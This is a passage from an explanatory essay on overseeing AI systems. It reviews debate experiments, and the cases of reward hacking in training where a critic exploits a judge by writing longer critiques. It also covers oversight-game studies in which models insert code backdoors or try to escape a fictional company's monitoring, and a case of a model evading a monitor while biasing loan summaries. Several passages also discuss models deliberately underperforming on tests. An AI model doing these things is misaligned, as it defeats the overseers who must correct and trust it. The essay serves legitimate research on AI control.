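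With this method, the result depends almost entirely on whether the advisers agree on the right answer, and very little on the judge's skill. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases on every question set, and the judge then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Judging the remaining cases perfectly would raise overall accuracy by only about 2 percentage points compared with tossing a coin.

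Advisers who changed their answers often didn't move to the right one. GPT-4o did so about 58% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 46%, GLM-4.6 66% and Kimi K2 54%. An adviser's decision to concede was therefore weak evidence that the other was right. Stated confidence didn't help much either. Jiang and colleagues treated "high" confidence as a 75% probability and scored it by squared error, so a high-confidence answer scored 0.06 if right and 0.56 if wrong. GLM-4.6 averaged about 0.07 when right and 0.54 when wrong, nearly the same as if it had always reported high confidence.

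The method also assumes that the advisers want to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues accept that dishonest advisers would defeat it, and argue that they would defeat debate too. But debate needs each side to want to expose the other, so one honest debater can be enough if the judge can understand what it exposes. In Jiang and colleagues' method, two advisers who share a wrong goal can agree, and the judge will accept the result.

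### Training a model to satisfy a weaker judge

In all these experiments except Arnesen and colleagues', the models had finished training. If a judge's verdicts determine the rewards during training, a small weakness in the judge can become a large one, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge mistakenly approves. AI researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent it.

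In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and its reward in that role was the share of votes against the solution.

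Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, against 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Accuracy with the critic also held up near its peak, which may matter more for tasks without known answers, because nobody could see when accuracy began to fall and stop the training in time.

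In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the model solved more problems but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Wells's model could already solve most of its easier problems before this training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long the model could reason.

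An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the proposer reply to the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies when they tested models that had already been trained. The results are compatible, because a reply that rarely changes a verdict could still make bad objections less rewarding during training.

Kenton and colleagues also prompted the model to behave as if it were misaligned. Training still made it more accurate, and the gain was larger with debate. This is some evidence that the rewards can override a goal the model starts with, although a goal given in a prompt may be much easier to override than one acquired in training.

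### If the judge can follow no step

A judge who can't follow an argument or check any part of it can't use what the debaters say to answer the question. If the debaters are equally persuasive, the judge will be right half the time. More rounds won't help, and neither will a better critic if the judge can't tell a real objection from an invented one.

Such a judge can still use facts about the debaters. For example, the judge could test a critic on questions with known answers, find that it is right 90% of the time, and adopt its verdicts on new questions. This forecasts outcomes as an Elo rating does, and it could work well as long as the new questions resemble the old ones and the critic keeps trying to be right. Agreement between two critics is similarly useful if they don't share errors or a goal of misleading the judge. In both cases the judge relies on the critics' competence and goals,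 and doesn't need their arguments.

Using this judge to train a model would be more dangerous than asking it for a single verdict. A judge who can't assess an argument's content may still favor length, fluency or confidence rather than choose at random, and training would then make the debaters better at supplying those. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge could solve two-thirds of the problems, yet the critic won almost every time by writing more.

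## Oversight games played across a measured gap

Most debate experiments test a few judges with a few pairs of debaters. These experiments can show whether a judge benefits, but not what would happen if the debaters kept getting stronger and the judge didn't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this. They had up to 14 language models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent that, and gave the models Elo ratings based on the results.

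### Two ratings for each model

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the system it oversees the Houdini. Each model plays both roles and gets a separate chess-style rating for each.

The study measures each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was rated 1103, and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, was rated 1377. All the models in the study are far weaker than today's best models.

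The study assumes that skill at a game improves with general ability only within a certain range. If g is a model's general ability, its rating at the game is

- E₁, if g is at or below a lower threshold g₁
- E₁ + α × (g − g₁), if g is between the two thresholds
- E₂, if g is at or above an upper threshold g₂

Below g₁, a player is too weak for small improvements to matter, like a toddler at chess. Above g₂, extra intelligence doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses. Between the thresholds, each extra point of general ability adds α rating points. Engels and colleagues use a straight line for simplicity and accept that the real relationship may be curved.

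The researchers tested this on a version of Nim in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs that played the game against each other. The ratings followed the expected shape, with a plateau at the bottom, a rise, and another plateau once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit well, possibly because Chatbot Arena voters reward answers they like as well as intelligence.

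Nim was a favourable test because a game with a known perfect strategy must have an upper plateau. Nobody knows whether a realistic oversight task has one, or where it would lie. If Houdinis reached their plateau early, a system could become much more intelligent without becoming any harder to oversee.

### Four games and their results

Mafia has six players, one of whom secretly belongs to the Mafia. Each night the Mafia player removes a villager, and each day the surviving players talk and then vote to remove someone. The villagers are the Guards and win by voting out the Mafia player, who wins if only one villager is left.

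In Debate, which lasts three rounds, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one particular input. The Guard reads the program and decides whether someone has tampered with it. The Houdini also loses if it can't produce a working backdoor in five attempts.

Wargames is a role-playing game about an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. The Houdini plays the AI and the Guard plays the company's monitoring system. In each of five rounds, both models send lists of actions to a third model, the narrator, which describes what happens. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped.

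The last column of the table gives estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. In these estimates, the overseer can add intermediate Guards wherever they would help.

| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
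| Mafia | Rises faster than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate does best largely because it is easy to win by luck. A judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half the time, so Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing. Debate also has a real advantage, because stronger debaters don't make the judge's task harder. The same model argues both sides, so a more persuasive model improves the case for the right answer as well as the case for the wrong one. But this can't be the whole explanation, since stronger Houdinis also gained little in Wargames, which has the lowest success rate. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should favour the Guard when the two sides are equally able, and reward extra ability in the Guard more than in the Houdini.

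They also state that random players almost never win the other three games, which is hard to reconcile with the rules of Mafia. If every vote removed a player at random, the villagers would win 38% of games that began with a vote and 47% of games that began with a night. A 13.5% win rate would be much worse than random voting, presumably because the Mafia player can talk the villagers into voting each other out.

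Backdoor Code has a different flaw. Every program that reaches the Guard contains a backdoor, so a Guard that rejected everything would never lose. Real overseers can't do this, because they would also reject the sound code. The game therefore measures how readily a model flags code as well as how well it can tell good code from bad.

The percentages for a 400-point gap also depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The estimate that Guards would win only 10% of the time comes from assuming that the Houdinis' steep line continues. Debate used only 20 questions from each of four sources, and on the questions from one source, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. The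 main results use questions about common misconceptions, so the stronger judges may have done better simply because they knew more of the answers.

### Overseeing a strong system in stages

A Guard that can't oversee a much stronger system directly might be able to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that model passes, it becomes the trusted Guard at the next level, and this repeats until a Guard is strong enough to oversee the target system. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. More levels make each gap smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every level.

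Suppose that one point of general ability is worth one rating point in both roles. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of levels, and A the number of rating points by which a Guard leads a Houdini of equal general ability. At each level the Houdini is D/n points more able than the Guard, so the Guard's chance of winning is

q = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))

and the chance of winning at all n levels is qⁿ.

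If the total gap is 800 rating points and the Guard's advantage is 400, then with one level the Houdini is 400 points ahead and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With two levels, each gap is 400 points, which cancels the Guard's advantage and makes both games even. Oversight succeeds only if the Guards win both, which happens 25% of the time. With four levels, a Guard wins each game 76% of the time and oversight succeeds 33% of the time. With 20 levels, a Guard wins each game 89% of the time, but the chance of winning all 20 is only 9%.

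| Levels | Gap at each level | Success if A = 0 | Success if A = 400 | Success if A = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25.0% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33.3% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 160 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 88.3% |
| 20 | 40 | below 0.1% | 9.3% | 77.9% |

The best number of levels therefore depends on the size of the gap and on how much the game favours the Guard. If a Guard has no advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, a single level is best, although its chances are poor. Extra levels only give it more games to lose. As the advantage becomes very large, the best number approaches

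D × ln(10) / 400

or about one level for every 174 points of general ability. That is 4.6 levels for a gap of 800 points.

The best number of levels also depends on how quickly each side improves. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, so the best number rises as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, Guards start with an advantage but Houdinis improve faster. One level works best at small gaps and two at medium gaps. At larger gaps one level is best again, because the stronger Guards are also at a disadvantage.

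Engels and colleagues played only single-level games, so they calculated all their results for nested oversight. They multiplied the chances of winning at each level, which assumes that a win at one level doesn't affect the chances at the next, and they acknowledge that real errors might build up or cancel out. The calculation also assumes that a system that loses to its Guard can serve as a trusted Guard itself. But catching a model that has put a backdoor in a program doesn't make the model trustworthy, and someone would still have to correct it and check that the correction worked. If the check failed at the second level, the third level would have a Guard that might not try to win, and the people in charge might be able to judge only the first level for themselves.

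A developer would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If oversight fails with probability p each time and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. This falls below one half after seven rounds if p is 10%, and after 69 rounds if p is 1%. By comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety standard for nuclear reactors that requires core damage to occur less than once in 10,000 years.

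### What the ratings leave out

The study's ratings are outcome forecasts that predict who will win but not how, so they can mislead an overseer about why a system is winning. Stronger Houdinis had higher ratings at Backdoor Code because more of their backdoors worked. An overseer who saw only the ratings might think the stronger models were better at hiding backdoors, but Guards caught working backdoors written by strong models about as often as those written by weak ones.

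An overseer who knew this would read the steep line differently. Once a model can nearly always produce a working backdoor, it can't gain more that way, so its rating should level off unless it also learns to hide backdoors better. If it does, the rating could keep rising, and Guards that had coped well until then might start to miss most backdoors. The overseer can't tell from the rating alone which of these will happen.

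The forecasts also take the system's goal as given, since the researchers told every Houdini to defeat the Guard. A success rate of 10% therefore estimates how often a system would get past its overseer if it tried, and doesn't help predict whether it would try. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play Wargames, so Engels and colleagues left it out. Its refusals are some evidence about what it was willing to do in a role-playing game, but they don't measure how well it would have played.

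A model that played badly on purpose would cause more trouble than one that openly refused, because its rating would be below its real strength and overseers would overestimate how well their Guards would do against it. The prompted models in this study had no obvious reason to do this, but a system that really wanted to escape oversight would have a reason if it knew that its overseers would use the ratings to decide how closely to watch it.

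### METR's reason for thinking the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks from its models and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about what the models can do, what they are inclined to do and how well safeguards would contain them. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for acting covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. If the models did have such a misalignment, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

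Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They thought the report gave far less evidence than was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

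METR could reach this forecast without knowing the models' goals. A beginner playing Deep Blue will lose whether or not they want to win, and a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever it wants. The forecast gets harder as the model gets stronger, because its goals begin to affect the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model wants to do something catastrophic and a 1% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The risk is 0.05%. If a stronger model had a 50% chance of success, the risk would be 2.5%, or 50 times as high, even if the developer had trained it the same way and it was no more likely to have a dangerous goal.

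The models may already have been approaching the limits that METR relied on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much greater access to Anthropic's data and published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold for that kind of risk. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

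As the gap grows, an overseer who wants to keep the risk low will need better evidence about the models' goals, or safeguards that work against a strong model that is trying to defeat them. Engels and colleagues' rough estimates give little reason to expect today's safeguards to keep working without improvement. Even if METR was right about the models of July 2026, a developer can't use the same argument for a successor until someone has measured its capabilities. Those measurements are reliable only if the successor performs as well as it can in the tests.

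## Language models: how well ascribed beliefs and goals predict them

A forecaster can take a chess engine's goal from the rules of chess, but an overseer must infer a language model's goals, usually from its past behaviour, before using them to predict what it will do.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed to the degree that assuming it pursues some goal helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from Dennett and turns it into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

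The formula needs a forecast of how a system with a given goal would act, and the forecast has to cover clumsy systems as well as perfect ones. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. If the system can see the current state s, this behaviour takes action d with probability

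p(d | s) = exp(β × Q(s, d)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, d′))

where the sum covers every available action d′. Q(s, d) is how well the goal fares on average after action d, and β represents competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. MEG is the amount by which the best forecast of this kind beats guessing evenly among the k available actions:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln p(d | s) − ln(1/k)]

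Here the sum covers all the system's decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does.

For example, a mouse that can go left or right might see which side the cheese is on and go towards it 90% of the time. The best forecast gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9, for an average log probability of 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325. A 50/50 forecast would score −ln 2, or −0.693. The mouse's MEG is the difference, ln 2 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moved at random would have an MEG of 0.

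The number measures evidence. After ten decisions by the 90% mouse, assuming it is after cheese will typically have predicted its moves about 40 times better than assuming it moves at random.

A mouse that ran away from the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because β can be negative. In deception chess, an adviser who wanted the player to lose could score as highly as one who wanted the player to win. MacDermott and colleagues note that such cases could have a minus sign, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

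If the overseer doesn't know the goal, the method can search many candidates and keep the one that predicts best, but this can produce too narrow a goal. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal area, which the researchers enlarged from one square to as many as four. As the area grew, MEG for the actual goal fell, because more routes led to success and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those squares were its whole goal.

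A wide capability gap creates a more basic difficulty, because someone has to supply Q. If an engine always picks the winning move out of two, but its overseer can tell which one wins only 75% of the time, the engine will seem to the overseer to pick the winning move 75% of the time. That gives a MEG of 0.13 instead of 0.69. An overseer who could only guess would get a MEG of 0. The further the engine is ahead of its overseer, the less goal-directed its individual moves appear. The overseer could ask another strong engine for Q, but would then have to trust that engine. They can still see that the first engine keeps winning, which is good evidence that it is trying to win, but only in fields where they can tell who won.

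A low MEG may also mean that nobody tested for the goal the system was pursuing. Some goals also make the measure useless. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards producing those responses, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. The goal has to concern an effect of the text. Even with such a goal, the score describes the system only in the situations where someone observed it.

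### What past behaviour can guarantee

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* calculates how much a forecaster can still rule out when the situation changes. Its assumptions are generous:

- The AI acts as if it has a causal model of the world.
- That model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the familiar setting.
- The AI takes whichever decision it expects to turn out best.
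- The observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve and has seen the results of each decision.

The observer doesn't know which causal model the AI has, and several may fit the record. So for any two decisions, d and d*, the observer asks how much better the AI expects d to turn out, and finds the lowest value that any fitting model allows:

minimum over fitting models of [expected result of d − expected result of d*]

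If this is above zero, the AI must prefer d, and the observer can rule out d*. If it is zero or below for every alternative to d*, the AI might choose d*.

The paper's example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar setting, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment B cures all of these patients and A cures half. The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure was healthy, so all of them might recover, or none.

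| Treatment | Cured in the familiar setting, with healthy blood pressure (share of all patients) | Possible cure rate once everyone has healthy blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 40% to 100% |

The AI may therefore believe that B is anything from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. The observer can't rule out either choice, even though the AI is competent and everyone knows its goal. If 90% of patients had had healthy blood pressure from the start, with the same success rates among them, the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B, because B would cure between 90% and 100% of patients in the new setting and A between 45% and 55%.

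If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, no record of past behaviour can rule anything out. Doubt about the goal also widens the range. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which also counts as healthy at least 90% of the cases the doctors do. The AI might then rate B up to 64 points worse than A, instead of up to 40. If the two notions of health have no known connection, the record is useless for this purpose.

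These are guarantees against the worst case, and a forecaster who is willing to bet can often do better. Many people would bet on B here, since it did better in the familiar setting. Researchers can test whether such bets are good ones for language models.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have a secret role, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

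Smolin and Wilder asked about each case in 16 ways. Three of the questions were about how likely an outcome was, and the other 13 required a decision. Most of the decision questions came in matched sets. For example, a model might have to recommend screening if the probability of kidney disease was at least one third. It might also have to accept or decline a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not, or decide whether to screen given that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test. Anyone who maximises the expected result should say yes to all three when the probability is above one third and no to all three when it is below.

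If the model really acts on a belief, a single number z between 0 and 1 should account for all its answers about a case. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability P of a "yes" follows

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

where b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated a and b for each question from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest, for instance predicting all 13 decisions from the three statements of probability.

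For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weak models were much worse. Wording also affected weak models' answers more, and these models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Predictions for the strongest models stayed accurate even for a type of question and a domain that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Replacing z with two numbers didn't improve the predictions.

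The most useful result for an overseer may be that, with the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance obtained from all the other answers together. An overseer who knows nothing about kidneys can ask the model for its estimate, compare it with the threshold in the instructions and predict the decision. This step forecast still works despite a capability gap, because the model does the difficult part, which is estimating the probability.

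The forecast works only if the model reports its estimate honestly. Nothing in these tests gave a model a reason to hide what it believed, and a model that pretended consistently across all 16 questions would look just as coherent as an honest one. The instructions also supplied the goal, so the study provides good evidence about ascribing beliefs but little evidence about ascribing goals. Every test was a single decision about a yes-or-no fact, but overseers also have to predict agents that work through long tasks.

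### Mistakes that serve no goal

Long tasks are where Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found models hardest to describe by a goal. A model may fail because it consistently aims at the wrong thing, or because it doesn't aim consistently at anything. To separate these, Hägele and colleagues had models attempt the same task many times and used the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance

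Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

If a model writes a program that passes a test in half of its attempts, the error is 0.5. Bias² and variance contribute 0.25 each, so incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, is 50%. If a second model's program passes in 90% of attempts, the error is 0.1 and variance is 0.09, so incoherence is 90%. The second model is more incoherent but much more reliable. The measure describes a model's failures, so a high value doesn't mean its overall behaviour is erratic.

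Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Among attempts at the same question, those longer than the median were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. The pattern is therefore not only due to harder questions taking longer. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time.

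Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

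Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This can be compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that beliefs predict stronger models better, because a model can act consistently on a belief within every run and still form a different belief each time. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's answers about one case fit together, whereas Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model makes the same mistake when it starts again.

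Smolin and Wilder found signs of this themselves. They had two of the less capable models reason about a case several times, then took several probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Predictions were generally better when they used answers from the same run. An overseer should therefore be careful about assuming that a belief ascribed to a model in one run will hold in the next.

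The studies suggest different conclusions about long tasks. Smolin and Wilder's evidence comes from short tasks, where Hägele and colleagues also found the least incoherence, so it offers little assurance about an agent that takes hundreds of steps. This incoherence matters even for forecasts of outcomes, because most of Hägele and colleagues' experiments measured variation in the result rather than in the steps leading to it.

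Averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged. But an agent can't average over several attempts when the first one can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues' forecast about wrong goals is less certain than their measurements. They think training rewarded roughly what people wanted in these tasks, but they warn that where it rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. So the study is no assurance that a capable model with a wrong goal would pursue it incoherently. The models they tested are also well behind today's best.

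### A language model looking for the exit

A model that takes a wrong step may lack the goal, or may have the goal and be mistaken about where it is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these cases by combining behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, to reach a goal square in grids drawn as text. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time.

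In the smallest grids, 7 squares wide, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% in the largest, 15 squares wide. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 67% of its moves were right in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the route rather than to incidental features of the layout.

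The model was less reliable when the grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned, from descriptions of games, that keys are worth having. A forecaster who knew only the goal in the instructions would not have expected the detour.

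The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, and it identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from the model's inaccurate map of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

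That may be true, but some wrong moves would fit the reconstructed grid by chance, since there are only four directions and two of them are often equally good. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves a little better than the reconstruction did, with about 87% of moves right on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal reversed this, but also made it easier for a move to count as right.

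Arghal and colleagues also found little evidence so far that the model uses the map their probe recovered. When they replaced activations in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe had read them, the model's moves didn't change. Its moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain other points. In Leela, by contrast, researchers often changed the move by altering the information about one square.

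Arghal and colleagues could count wrong moves only because a simple search program finds the shortest path. In a task that only the model could do well, nobody would have known which moves were wrong and needed explaining.

### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main complaint is that there is no general rule for how detailed a description of a goal should be. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or a full stomach. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. One can always add another condition to the description.

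MacDermott and colleagues also describe a maze that contains no cheese. A mouse that searches it thoroughly and a mouse that just wanders do equally well at getting cheese, and both have a MEG of 0. They deliberately built the measure so that a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect. This is a serious limitation for an overseer, because a model with a goal it has never had a chance to achieve will show no sign of that goal until it gets the chance.

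Predicting an agent from its beliefs and goals is harder when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An overseer would face the same problem with an AI system that adjusts its behaviour to the overseer's expectations.

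They conclude that a score like MEG measures how well a formal description fits a system but doesn't reveal a goal inside it. They would keep such measures, but prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations without first deciding what the agents want. They admit that a simulation is useful only to the extent that it resembles real use, which keeps changing.

An overseer can accept most of this, but the point about detail is still a problem. If all the cheese so far has been yellow, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants yellow things will behave alike until they find something yellow that isn't cheese, such as a lemon.

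### When the belief and the goal are both uncertain

Smolin and Wilder could infer beliefs because their instructions fixed the goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes what happens when neither the beliefs nor the goal is fixed. In one example, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which decided whether to grant the loans. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people.

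A plan and a habit would produce the same summaries but lead to different forecasts. If someone switched off the monitor and told the model so, a model with a plan might start to mention nationality openly, while one with a habit would carry on as before. The paper recommends tests of this sort, which change what the model has reason to believe and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

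Such tests are harder to run on language models than on animals, because a change in the prompt can alter more than the experimenter intended. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when they presented strong evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. They think Gemini had probably come to believe that it was Qwen. Prompts from a set of honesty tests gave Gemini a character to play, but it nearly always returned to its usual identity when told it could stop roleplaying. One of those prompts made it a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. Gemini lied to the president, but it also described its own military posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. A forecaster who treated this as a genuine attempt to deceive might badly misjudge what Gemini would do with a real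 breach.

An observer can often settle such questions about people and animals by comparing their words with their actions. This isn't possible with a model that only converses, because it produces only words. The paper suggests that agents may be easier to interpret because they also act.

### Looking inside or watching more closely

One response is to look for beliefs and goals inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use interpretability research to argue that language models meet key conditions in several philosophical theories of representation. They find inconclusive evidence on whether models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

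Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that present tools are too crude to identify a belief. A probe may show that a model internally marks certain statements as true, but people also act on statements they accept without believing. A defence lawyer, for example, may proceed for the whole trial on the basis that the client is innocent. Telling belief from acceptance requires changing the circumstances, because a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when the stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on what the person is trying to do. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained on true and false sentences could draw this distinction. They want researchers to start from behaviour across many settings and use internal methods alongside it.

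A language model may also have no internal representation of the belief or goal ascribed to it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to reveal an attack by another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because each one can emerge separately from its search for good moves.

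Arghal and colleagues argue for looking inside the system anyway. A system may fail because it lacks the ability, not the goal, and a system with a bad goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal. More behavioural testing would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't solve the second if the system could recognise the tests. An overseer might then use a probe that had been accurate when people already knew what the model believed or wanted. But the overseer would need the probe most when a model was hiding its goal, and then they couldn't use the model's behaviour to check that the probe still worked.

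## Three forecasts from goals that failed

An overseer who can't confirm a system's goals by looking inside it has to assume some goals and forecast from those. In 1997 Garry Kasparov seems to have read a plan into a move that Deep Blue made because of a bug. He was wrong about the machine's competence on that one move. In 2025 and 2026, researchers told language models to win at chess, and many of the models looked for ways to win other than playing well. Someone forecasting those experiments could have been right about the goal and still wrong about how the models would pursue it. In a third, hypothetical case, a model covertly does worse work on safety research than it could, and its overseer assumes the wrong goal.

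### A bug that looked like a plan

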